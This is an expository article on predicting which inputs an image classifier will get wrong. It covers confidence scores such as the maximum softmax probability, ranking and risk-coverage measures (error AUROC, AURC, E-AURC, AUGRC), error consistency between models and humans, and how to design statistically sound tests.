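# Predicting Which Inputs a Classifier Will Get Wrong

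## An error rate does not say which inputs are wrong

Error prediction means estimating how likely a classifier is to be wrong on each input. Researchers also call it misclassification detection or failure detection, and it overlaps with selective classification, in which a system withholds its least confident answers. It is useful wherever a mistake is worse than a delay. For example, a hospital can use it to send doubtful scans to a radiologist before anyone acts on the classifier's answers.

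A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks whose last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "fox" and "dog" become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier returns "cat", the class with the largest output, and that output, 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The MSP is the standard baseline for a confidence score, which is a number for one prediction that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right.

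Testing a classifier means comparing its predictions with the true labels on a set of inputs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives each input a failure label of 1 if the predicted class differs from the true class and 0 if it matches. The inputs with a failure label of 1 form the misclassified set, and the error rate is their share of all the inputs tested. A classifier that gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong has an error rate of 10%, whichever 100 images they are.

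### The error rate as an average

A trained classifier normally gives the same output every time it meets the same input, so with a fixed true label its answer is simply right or wrong. Probability enters because the person who has to decide whether to trust the answer does not have the true label. That person does have other things: the input itself, the logits, perhaps the time of day or the make of the camera. Write *s* for whatever is observable. The probability of error given *s* is the share of wrong predictions among all inputs that look the same in those respects:

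r(s) = P(predicted label ≠ true label | s)

By the law of total probability, the average of r(s), weighted by how often each value of *s* occurs, equals the overall error rate for any choice of *s*. If *s* contains only the fact that the image came from the test set, r(s) equals the error rate for every image and can't distinguish between them. With a more informative *s*, r(s) is closer to zero for some inputs and well above the average for others. An error predictor is any procedure that estimates r(s), or at least ranks inputs by it.

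Three invented classifiers show how much this can matter. Each labels 1,000 images. For each classifier, the user rejects the 200 images with the lowest confidence scores and accepts the other 800, a coverage of 80%. The accepted error rate is the error rate among those 800 predictions.

| Classifier | Errors in 1,000 | Errors among the 200 least confident | Errors among the 800 accepted | Accepted error rate |
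|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 2.5% |
| B | 100 | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| C | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0% |

For classifier A, the probability of error is 0.40 in the low-confidence group and 0.025 in the rest, so the overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10. For classifier B, the probability is 0.10 in both groups, so the user could expect the same result from rejecting 200 images at random. Classifier C has twice the error rate of the other two, but the user who rejects 200 of its predictions accepts no errors.

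C is still not the best of the three for every purpose. A user who can review only 100 images would reject 100 of C's errors and accept the other 100. The error rate among the accepted images would be 100 in 900, or about 11%, which is worse than accepting everything from A. The ranking of the classifiers depends on the coverage, so researchers use summary measures that combine results across all coverages.

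### Why error predictors rank inputs instead of naming errors

Even in A's low-confidence group, 120 of the 200 predictions are right, so an error predictor that flagged the whole group as "wrong" would be mistaken 60% of the time. It is normal for most predictions in a low-confidence group to be right.

If someone can identify a group of inputs on which a two-class classifier is wrong more than half the time, they can build a better classifier by swapping the labels in that group. Suppose a spam filter is wrong on 70% of the messages in such a group. Swapping "spam" and "legitimate" there reduces this to 30%. If the group makes up a tenth of all mail, the overall error rate drops by four percentage points. In general, swapping the labels in a group that makes up a share *g* of the inputs, and on which the classifier is wrong with probability *q*, lowers the error rate by g(2q − 1). After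 all such corrections, no identifiable group has a probability of error above one half, so that is the highest probability an error predictor can justifiably assign to any input.

The same ceiling appears in work on rejection costs. *Classifiers With a Reject Option for Early Time-Series Classification* (2013), a paper on identifying odours from sensor readings, sets the cost of a wrong decision at 1 and notes that rejection never occurs if it costs more than 1/2. With two classes, choosing the more likely label has an expected cost of at most 1/2, so rejecting at a higher cost is always worse.

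Classifier C therefore cannot be a sensible two-class classifier. Swapping the labels of its 200 least confident predictions would leave it with no errors.

With more than two classes, knowing that a label is wrong does not determine which label is right. Suppose 40% of a group of dog photographs show one breed, 30% a second and 30% a third, and nothing observable separates them. The best single label for the group is the first breed, which is wrong 60% of the time. When *K* classes are all equally likely, even the best label is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K, which is 0.9 for ten classes and 0.999 for a thousand. An error predictor can therefore flag some predictions as wrong and probably be right. Relabelling a group reduces errors only if another class is more common in it than the predicted one, which is a stronger condition than the prediction being wrong more than half the time.

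The argument applies only to groups that someone can recognise in advance, and only when they have enough labelled examples to establish the error rate. A group made up of predictions already found to be wrong has an error rate of 100%, but this doesn't help predict errors in the next batch. The argument also assumes that someone has acted on the labels. A classifier running on data unlike its training data can get most of a group wrong for months before anyone collects the labels that would show it.

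### Label noise and ambiguous inputs

No predictor can identify every error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can abstain, describes regions of the data where the input does not fully determine the label. Two classes overlap there, and more training data will not separate them. For example, a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is a shape that some writers have produced when they meant 4 and others when they meant 9.

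On such an input, even a classifier with the exact class probabilities would err with probability one minus the largest of them. The average of this quantity over all inputs is the Bayes error rate, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on the task. An error predictor is still useful here because it can give the doubtful digit a low score, but it cannot identify which of a hundred such digits the classifier will get wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues add that the overlap may come from missing features, so the limit depends on what the system observes. For example, the rest of the postcode might show whether the digit is a 4.

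Wrong labels in the test data also limit how well errors can be predicted. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 test images are mislabeled for reasons unrelated to what they show, and that the classifier is right about all 1,000. The test records 30 errors. No score computed from the image or the network can find them better than chance, so rejecting 200 images removes about 6 of them and leaves about 24 among the 800 accepted. The recorded error rate among accepted images stays near 3% at any coverage. Labeling mistakes that follow a pattern can be predicted. If annotators regularly confuse two breeds of terrier, an error predictor trained on their labels can learn to give terriers lower scores, and it will then partly be predicting the annotators' mistakes.

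Filtering out the bad labels automatically would help, but there is an obstacle in principle. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, counts a prediction as an error when it differs from the classification the teacher intends, whatever the recorded label, and sorts errors by cause. Mislabelling errors come from wrong labels in the training data. Learner errors occur when the training algorithm misses a solution that was available to it. Representation errors occur when no available solution fits, for instance because the features do not distinguish two objects. Boundary errors disappear once the example, correctly labelled, is added to the training set.

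Meek shows that a machine cannot, in general, tell mislabelling errors from representation errors. His example has two objects, one labelled 1 and the other 0. The second label may be a mistake, and both objects should be labelled 1, or the labels may be right and the system lacks the feature that separates the objects. The data fit both explanations equally well, although a person who looks at the objects may see at once which is true. Anyone evaluating an error predictor would therefore benefit from having a person check the high-confidence errors, because some may be correct predictions with wrong labels.

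### Equal error rates, different errors

Two classifiers with the same error rate may share all of their errors or none. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this overlap which they call error consistency. It starts from the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong. Two accurate classifiers will agree in this sense quite often by luck: if their accuracies are *p* and *q* and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond that level as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

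κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose classifiers A and B from the table labelled the same 1,000 images. Each is 90% accurate, so the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If both are wrong on the same 10 images, the observed agreement is also 0.82 and κ is 0. If both are wrong on the same 60, both are right on 860, so the observed agreement is 0.92 and κ is about 0.56. If all 100 of their errors are on the same images, κ is 1.

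Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) later gave κ a more concrete interpretation in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If classifiers A and B are equally accurate, and B copies A's result on some images and answers independently on the rest, κ is the probability that B copies A. A κ of 0.56 is what we would see if B copied A's result on 56% of images.

Geirhos and colleagues compared human observers with sixteen convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the dominant design for image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 broad categories, to which the researchers also mapped the networks' outputs. The images included line drawings, silhouettes, and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three kinds, the networks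 agreed with one another more than the humans did. The highest κ was 0.793, between two networks of quite different design and depth. On the cue conflict images, κ was 0.068 between a standard network called ResNet-50 and the human observers, compared with 0.331 between one human and another.

Klein and colleagues give two reasons to read such figures with care. First, a difference in accuracy limits κ. In the silhouette experiment, humans were right 75% of the time on average and the networks 54%, so κ could not exceed about 0.56, however alike the errors were. Second, κ is noisy. In their simulations, confidence intervals obtained by resampling the trials were still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and the line drawing and silhouette experiments had 160 trials per observer. When they reanalysed a later benchmark with 52 models, the general gap between humans and machines remained, but many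 of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant. The gap has not closed with newer models. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for vision models trained on web-scale data, reports κ values between models and humans of 0.15 to 0.45.

The strong agreement among networks suggests that many errors depend more on the image, or on the training data the networks share, than on the particular network. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) found this pattern in the ImageNet validation set. Of the images, 46.0% were "trivial", meaning that every model in the study classified them correctly, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning that every model failed, even after allowing for label errors. The models could differ only on the remaining 42.5%. People predicted with 81.4% accuracy which images were trivial and which were impossible for CNNs. This fits with the low human κ values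 above, because people can predict that a network will fail on an image without failing on it themselves. The agreement among networks mostly helps someone building an error predictor, because a record of where one network fails partly predicts where other networks with similar training will fail.

It carries over less well when the training differs. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, looked at one image at a time across many models. They trained networks repeatedly, grouped the results by overall accuracy, and asked how often the models at each level of accuracy classified a given image correctly. The resulting curve is the image's accuracy profile. (The probability here runs over training runs, whereas r(s) runs over inputs that look alike to one finished classifier.) Averaged over the test distribution, the profiles must reproduce the overall accuracy,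 but individual images can do almost anything:

- Easy images are ones that even weak models get right.
- Hard images defeat even the strongest models, sometimes because the label is wrong or ambiguous.
- For compatible images, the chance of a correct answer closely tracks overall accuracy.
- Non-monotone images get worse over some range as overall accuracy improves.

In one non-monotone case, a photograph labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a football. Weaker models miss the ball and give the expected answer, while stronger ones detect it and move away from the label. To show that ambiguity does not explain every case, Kaplun and colleagues assembled CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of 1,000 images in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They first kept only images that a separate, much stronger model classified correctly, to guard against bad labels, and then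 took the 100 most non-monotone images in each class. As models improved from 60% to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on the new set fell by about 20%. Because the researchers picked the images for this property, the result shows that such a set can exist, not how common these images are. However, the effect also held for a network design they had not used to select the images.

At the same overall accuracy, networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 had clearly different profiles from networks first trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet training also removed most of the non-monotone behaviour. Network design made little difference by comparison. A builder who replaces a classifier with a pretrained one of equal accuracy should therefore expect errors on different inputs and test the error predictor again.

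### Before deployment, before the classifier runs, and after

The information available to an error predictor depends on when it runs. After the classifier has run but before the true label is known, *s* can include the input, the logits, the MSP and the features, which are numbers the network computes internally. Most published methods work at this point. Hendrickx and colleagues use the term "dependent rejector" for a component that uses the classifier's output to decide whether to reject, and they point out that its quality depends heavily on the quality of the confidence score it receives.

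Before the classifier runs, only the input is available for predicting an error. What the survey calls a separated rejector works at this stage, passing on only the inputs it accepts. It works with any classifier, and when the classifier needs a lot of computation, it avoids running it on inputs that the user would reject anyway. But because it shares no information with the classifier, it often misses that classifier's particular mistakes. According to the survey, designers typically use it only to catch inputs unlike the training data. A second model trained on a classifier's past errors can also predict errors from the input alone.

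Before deployment there are no individual inputs to score, so the forecast has to be about groups. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 validation images were taken at night, and that the classifier makes 45 of its 100 errors on them. Its error rate is then 30% at night and about 6.5% otherwise, which may be enough to decide that the system should run only by day. Group forecasts can hold up well even where results on single images are erratic. Kaplun and colleagues found that accuracy on the dog classes of a re-collected ImageNet test set rose closely in line with overall ImageNet accuracy. But a group rate is still an average, so the 30% rate does not identify which 45 of the 150 night images the classifier gets wrong.

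Predicting errors at any of these moments is different from reducing them. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish preventing failures, by making the classifier more robust, from detecting the failures that remain. They argue for evaluating the two together, because a method that makes the classifier worse may add easily detected errors and so appear good at detection.

### From the reject option to the softmax baseline

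The idea of letting a classifier abstain, or reject an input, comes from machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated worn print and device noise as a problem in statistical decision theory. One of its criteria was to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate. *General Character Recognition Issues*, part of VisionBib's annotated bibliography of computer vision, lists it as the first paper to introduce rejection into classification. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rejection rule and derived a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection.

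The question arose again with neural networks, because they often give wrong answers with high softmax outputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) defined "error and success prediction" as a task with standard datasets and measures, and proposed the MSP as the baseline. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an error rate of 4.96%. The mean MSP on the images it got wrong was 0.80, so reading the MSP as the probability of being correct would have greatly overstated the reliability of these predictions. The MSP was much more useful for ranking predictions. A randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. The figure was 97% for handwritten digits, 87% for the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 82% for classifying film reviews as positive or negative.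 Six years later, when Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from several separate lines of research, the MSP still performed best overall.

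## Measuring how well errors are predicted

The 93% that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for the MSP on CIFAR-10 is an error AUROC, one of several measures for judging confidence scores. Which score comes out best often depends on the measure, and a small example shows why. In the table below, a classifier has labelled ten images. The rows run from the most confident prediction to the least, and each row shows the result of accepting that prediction and all those above it. The sixth and ninth predictions are wrong, so the classifier's accuracy is 0.8.

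| Rank | Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Accepted error rate | Share of all ten both accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.96 | right | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.93 | right | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.88 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.81 | right | 0.7 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.74 | right | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
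| 9 | 0.62 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.55 | right | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.2 |

### Error AUROC and other ranking measures

The error AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one correct and one wrong prediction, in which the correct prediction has the higher confidence. A tied pair counts as half. The list has 8 correct predictions and 2 errors, which make 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. Five correct predictions rank above the error at rank 6 and seven rank above the error at rank 9, so the error AUROC is 12/16 = 0.75. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correct predictions accepted against the share of errors accepted as the confidence threshold falls. That area equals the share of pairs in the right order.

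Error AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all ten confidences would not change the order within any pair, so the measure works equally well for probabilities, distances and any other kind of score. It also does not depend on how many errors the classifier makes. With an error AUROC of 0.95, a user who accepts most predictions will accept few errors from an accurate classifier but many from a poor one.

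Some papers report the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, often written FPR95. Its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. Jaeger and colleagues treat correct predictions as positive, so a false positive is an error that the user accepts. FPR95 is then the share of errors the user accepts when keeping 95% of the correct predictions. With eight correct predictions, keeping at least 95% means keeping all eight. The threshold drops to rank 10, so the user accepts both errors and FPR95 is 100%.

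If errors are the positive class, FPR95 is the share of correct predictions that the user must reject to catch 95% of the errors. On the same list, catching both errors means rejecting everything from rank 6 down, which includes three of the eight correct predictions, or 37.5%. Two published values are comparable only if they treat the same class as positive.

Either way, FPR95 describes a single threshold. When correct predictions are the positive class, that threshold depends on the least confident of them. If the two errors were at ranks 5 and 10, the error AUROC would still be 0.75, but FPR95 would fall from 100% to 50%. The measure suits a user who has decided to keep 95% of the correct answers, but it is of little use to others.

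Average precision, with errors as the positive class, works from the bottom of the list upwards. At each error, it takes the share of errors among the predictions rejected so far, then averages these shares. At rank 9, one of the two rejected predictions is an error, and at rank 6, two of the five are, so the average precision is (0.5 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.45. On a large dataset, random scores get an average precision close to the error rate, so a less accurate classifier has a higher baseline. Jaeger and colleagues note that this measure is typically highest at the beginning of training, when the classifier makes the most mistakes.

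### AURC and E-AURC

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted predictions against coverage. On the list, the error rate stays at zero up to a coverage of 0.5 and jumps to 0.167 at the first error. It then falls as more correct predictions are accepted, jumps again at the second error, and ends at the overall error rate of 0.2. A clinic that knows how many scans its radiologists can review needs only the error rate at the corresponding coverage.

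AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is useful when the coverage isn't known in advance. For the list, it is the mean of the ten accepted error rates, 0.086. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) interpret AURC as the accepted error rate a user should expect if the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random. A classifier can lower its AURC by making fewer errors or by giving its errors lower confidence, which is why Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for failure detection.

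E-AURC, or excess AURC, subtracts the best AURC possible at the same accuracy. On the list, the best ordering puts the two errors at ranks 9 and 10, which gives an AURC of 0.031, so the E-AURC is 0.055. On a large dataset, a perfect ordering has no accepted errors until coverage reaches the accuracy. Beyond that point, the accepted error rate at coverage *c* is (c − acc)/c, where acc is the accuracy. Integrating this from acc to 1 gives the value to subtract:

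best AURC = (1 − acc) + acc × ln(acc)

This is 0.005 at 90% accuracy and 0.021 at 80%. (The formula in Jaeger and colleagues appears to contain a misprint, because it doesn't give an E-AURC of zero for a perfect ordering.)

E-AURC still depends on accuracy, although the subtraction was meant to remove that effect and leave a pure measure of ranking. With random scores, the accepted error rate is the same at every coverage, so AURC equals the error rate and E-AURC equals −acc × ln(acc). That is 0.095 for a classifier with 90% accuracy and 0.179 for one with 80%, although both rankings are equally useless.

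AURC results can also depend on the code used to compute them. Jaeger and colleagues found two faults in earlier public implementations. The first was to put tied predictions in an arbitrary order and treat each as a separate step, which added noise wherever many scores were equal, especially at 0 and 1. The second was to let the error rate among accepted predictions drop to zero below the lowest coverage the scores could produce, which unfairly favored methods that gave many predictions the same top score.

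### AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed replacing the accepted error rate with the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, shown in the last column of the table. The accepted error rate can fall as the user accepts more predictions, but this share can only rise or stay level. AUGRC is the area under the curve of this share plotted against coverage. For the list, the area is exactly 0.060 if straight lines join the points, starting from zero at zero coverage.

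The same number follows from the accuracy and the error AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − error AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

For the list, this is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.040 + 0.020 = 0.060.

The formula can be derived by drawing two inputs at random and using the first one's confidence as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the second input is both wrong and above that threshold. This can happen in two ways. If the first input is correct and the second is wrong, which has probability acc × (1 − acc), the second has the higher confidence with probability 1 − error AUROC. If both are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)², the second has the higher confidence half the time.

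Lower AUGRC values are better, and the maximum is ½. AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or the error AUROC rises and the other stays fixed. Traub and colleagues made this property one of five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds, and found that neither AURC nor E-AURC satisfies it.

We can use the formula to compare a more accurate classifier with one that has better confidence scores. A classifier with 90% accuracy and random scores has an AUGRC of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.050. One with 80% accuracy and an error AUROC of 0.95 has an AUGRC of 0.05 × 0.16 + 0.020 = 0.028. Averaged over all coverages, the more accurate classifier leaves more undetected errors, and it would need an error AUROC above about 0.74 to leave fewer.

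However, the average hides a limit on the classifier with 80% accuracy. At coverage *c*, it must accept errors on at least a share *c* − 0.8 of all inputs, however well it ranks them. The classifier with 90% accuracy accepts errors on a share 0.1*c*. Above a coverage of about 89%, this second classifier leaves fewer errors, even though its scores are random. It is therefore the better choice for a user who can reject only one prediction in twenty.

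### How much a confident error should count

AURC heavily weights errors near the top of the confidence ranking. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weight. AURC is an error rate that weights each error by −ln(1 − G), where *G* is the share of inputs whose confidence is no higher than that of the error. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69. In a test of 1,000 images, an error on the most confident prediction has a weight of about 7.5, roughly eleven times as much. In AUGRC, the weight falls linearly from the top of the ranking to the bottom, so the top error counts only about twice as much as the middle one.

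The table below shows what this does to four lists of ten predictions. The first is the list from the start of this section.

| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Error AUROC | AURC | E-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 9 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.086 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| 6, 9, 10 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.096 | 0.031 | 0.065 |
| 1, 10 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.100 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.194 | 0.165 |

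The list with errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6 has lower accuracy and a lower error AUROC than the list with errors at ranks 1 and 10, yet its AURC is better. Traub and colleagues constructed a similar case with 20 predictions and found a real one on CIFAR-10. They compared confidence scores from DeepGamblers, a method that trains the classifier with an option to abstain, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a higher error AUROC, but a worse AURC. The classifier made 446 errors, and a few of the most confident ones were enough to reverse the AURC comparison.

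Those few errors were also dubious, because the images were highly ambiguous or had wrong labels. A classifier that confidently gives the right answer on a mislabelled test image receives the largest possible penalty under AURC, so a handful of labelling mistakes can determine which of two methods scores better.

The choice of metric also affected a larger benchmark, in which Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. Three of the four researchers who had recommended AURC in 2022 later advised against it.

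I don't think this makes AURC simply wrong. Someone who plans to accept only the three most confident predictions of ten should prefer errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6 to errors at ranks 1 and 10, because all three accepted predictions would then be correct.

 

At a coverage of 0.4 the two lists tie, and at every higher coverage the list with errors at ranks 1 and 10 is better. The AURC result therefore depends on the three lowest coverages, where each accepted error rate is computed from only a few predictions. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the user might use coverages that low. Traub and colleagues still use the accepted error rate for systems with a known threshold, and they suggest computing AUGRC over only the relevant coverages when an application rules out others.

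AURC and E-AURC remained in common use after this criticism. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues still called AURC the foremost measure for classifiers that can abstain. They also kept it because its weights depend only on rank, which lets it serve as a training objective, and they used it to fine-tune networks. Other researchers report E-AURC because it equals the average distance from a perfect ordering and lets them compare new results with old ones.

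### Comparing scores from different classifiers

In the table of four lists, the list with errors at ranks 6, 9 and 10 differs from the original only in that the least confident prediction, which was right, is now wrong. The classifier is therefore worse, yet the error AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.90 and E-AURC also improves, because the new error is easy to detect. AURC and AUGRC both get worse, as they should.

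Many methods for producing confidence scores also change the classifier. They add a term to the training objective or average several outputs, which changes the predicted labels. Each method then has its own set of errors to detect, so their error AUROCs are not directly comparable.

Jaeger and colleagues found a case in which this reverses the ranking of two methods. ConfidNet is a small network that learns to estimate how much probability the classifier gives to the true class. Its developers had reported that it detected errors better than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, ConfidNet did have the higher error AUROC, but the dropout classifier was more accurate. The CIFAR-100 results below are for test images like the training images, and the AUGRC values come from the later analysis by Traub and colleagues.

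| Measure | ConfidNet | Monte Carlo dropout | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.3% | 75.5% | dropout |
| Error AUROC | 0.889 | 0.875 | ConfidNet |
| AURC | 0.0727 | 0.0670 | dropout |
| AUGRC | 0.0575 | 0.0531 | dropout |

Dropout has the lower AUGRC because its accuracy is higher. ConfidNet has a small advantage in the ranking term of the formula (0.0217, against 0.0231 for dropout), but dropout's advantage in the accuracy term is four times as large (0.0300, against 0.0356 for ConfidNet). At 73.3% accuracy, ConfidNet would need an error AUROC of about 0.91 to match dropout's AUGRC.

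On CIFAR-10 the pattern was the same but the differences were tiny, with error AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.941 and accuracies of 94.3% and 94.5%. Differences this small need careful testing before anyone relies on them.

Error AUROC is still a good measure when every score ranks the predictions of the same classifier. Accuracy is then constant, so AUGRC and error AUROC always put the scores in the same order. AURC may order them differently, because it depends on where in the ranking the errors fall.

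### How far a better ranking could help

A perfect ordering places every correct prediction above every error. At coverage *c*, its accuracy among accepted predictions is 1 if *c* is no greater than acc, and acc/*c* otherwise. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap. The average gap over all coverages is E-AURC.

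Part of the gap may be impossible to close, because a perfect ordering requires knowing how each prediction turned out. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier is right on input *x*. The best a score can do is rank inputs by p(x). Write B(c) for the accuracy among the share *c* of inputs with the highest p(x), and S(c) for the accuracy among the inputs that the actual score accepts. Then, for any classifier and any score:

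gap(c) = [min(1, acc/c) − B(c)] + [B(c) − S(c)]

The difference min(1, acc/c) − B(c) comes from outcomes that the input does not determine, so re-ranking cannot remove it. The difference B(c) − S(c) comes from ranking the inputs wrongly. Both differences are nonnegative, and they add up to the gap. If the input fully determines the true label, p(x) is always 0 or 1 and the whole gap is due to wrong ranking.

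Classifier A from the previous section has an error probability of 0.40 on a fifth of the inputs and 0.025 on the rest. Suppose that nothing observable separates the inputs within either group. At 80% coverage, a perfect ordering would give an accuracy of 1, the best achievable score would give 0.975 by accepting the safer group, and a random score would give 0.90. A better ranking would remove 0.075 of the random score's 0.10 gap from perfect, but no score can remove the other 0.025. Averaged over all coverages, the random score's E-AURC is 0.095, of which 0.028 comes from undetermined outcomes and 0.067 from wrong ranking.

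On real data, p(x) is unknown, so the split is usually impossible to measure directly. Several independent labels for each image would help, because they show how often people disagree about it.

Rabanser and Papernot propose a more detailed account, in which the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

- Label noise is the Bayes error rate on the accepted inputs.
- Approximation error measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one on those inputs.
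- Ranking error is B(c) − S(c), as above.
- Statistical error comes from testing on a finite sample and shrinks with the square root of its size.
- A remainder covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

The list is a useful checklist, but the inequality does not hold with the terms as the main text defines them. The approximation term in the displayed proof is the average of p(x) minus an indicator that is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. This average is zero because p(x) is the expected value of that indicator. By this proof, the gap would equal label noise plus ranking error, which leaves out the errors of a classifier that chooses worse labels than it could.

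The bound fails in a simple case. Suppose every input has a 30% chance of belonging to class 1 and a 70% chance of belonging to class 0, and the classifier always answers 1. Its accuracy is 0.3. At any coverage up to 0.3, a perfect ordering would have an accuracy of 1, so the gap is 0.7. The label noise is 0.3, because the best answer, 0, is wrong 30% of the time. The paper defines approximation error as the average difference between p(x) and the probability of class 1, which are equal here, so this error is zero. Ranking error is also zero, since all inputs are alike. With unlimited data and no shift, the terms add up to 0.3, which is less than the gap.

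The inequality would hold if approximation error were redefined as the extra errors the classifier makes compared with the best possible labels. In the example, approximation error would be 0.4 and the sum would be 0.7. But label noise and approximation error would then add up to the accepted error rate, which is never smaller than the gap, so the bound would hold even without the ranking term. Unlike the two-part split, it would not show how much of the gap a better score could close.

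The paper's experiments do not depend on the proof. Rabanser and Papernot trained a simple convolutional network and two larger ones on CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, and found larger gaps for the weaker networks. They also found lower accuracy at a given coverage on CIFAR images whose labels human annotators disagreed about. Comparing the networks requires care because a less accurate classifier can have a much larger E-AURC without ranking inputs any worse, as the random scores showed.

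### Designing a test

A sound test uses separate data for training the classifier, training the error predictor, tuning settings or a threshold, and measuring the final result. Using the same images for tuning and final measurement makes the result look too good, because the builder has picked the settings that happened to work best on those images. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for tuning and measured results on the other 9,000.

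The simplest way to compare confidence scores is to evaluate them all on the same recorded predictions from one fixed classifier. The MSP should be included as the baseline. If a method changes the classifier, a fair comparison has to be between complete systems, using accuracy together with either AUGRC or the error rate on accepted inputs at the intended coverage. The architecture and the rest of the training should stay the same, so that any difference comes from the method. Each method also needs several training runs, because it may do well in one by luck.

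Comparisons between methods should be paired. With the bootstrap, this means drawing a new sample from the test images with replacement, calculating the chosen measure for both methods on that sample, and recording the difference. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval for the true difference. Difficult images affect both methods, so much of the chance variation cancels out. If each error AUROC has a standard error of 0.023 and their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard error of about 0.010, compared with 0.033 if the two results were treated as independent.

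Traub and colleagues also resampled the test images, 500 times for each dataset, but then applied a significance test that treated the 500 results as separate observations. With such a test, increasing the number of resamples can make a tiny difference significant without any new data. The interval of differences does not have this problem.

The precision of an error AUROC depends mainly on the number of errors, which is usually much smaller than the number of images. The Hanley-McNeil formula is a standard approximation for its standard error. Write *A* for the error AUROC, *m* for the number of errors and *n* for the number of correct predictions:

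SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

An error AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.023 when measured on 1,000 images with 70 errors, and about 0.007 on 10,000 images with 708 errors. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.87 to 0.97 in the smaller test and 0.91 to 0.93 in the larger one. Many published improvements would be too small to detect in the smaller test.

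The formula assumes particular shapes for the two score distributions, and its result depends on which class is treated as abnormal. The figures above are for errors as the abnormal class. Swapping the classes gives 0.011 and 0.003, less than half as much. The larger values are safer for planning a test, and the bootstrap is better for analysing the results because it uses the actual scores.

When errors are rare, the standard error at this AUROC is close to 0.19 divided by the square root of the number of errors. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 350 errors. A classifier with a 7% error rate makes that many on 5,000 images, but one with a 1% error rate makes that many only on 35,000. The test set therefore has to be larger for better classifiers, and for separate results on night images, rare classes or individual hospitals.

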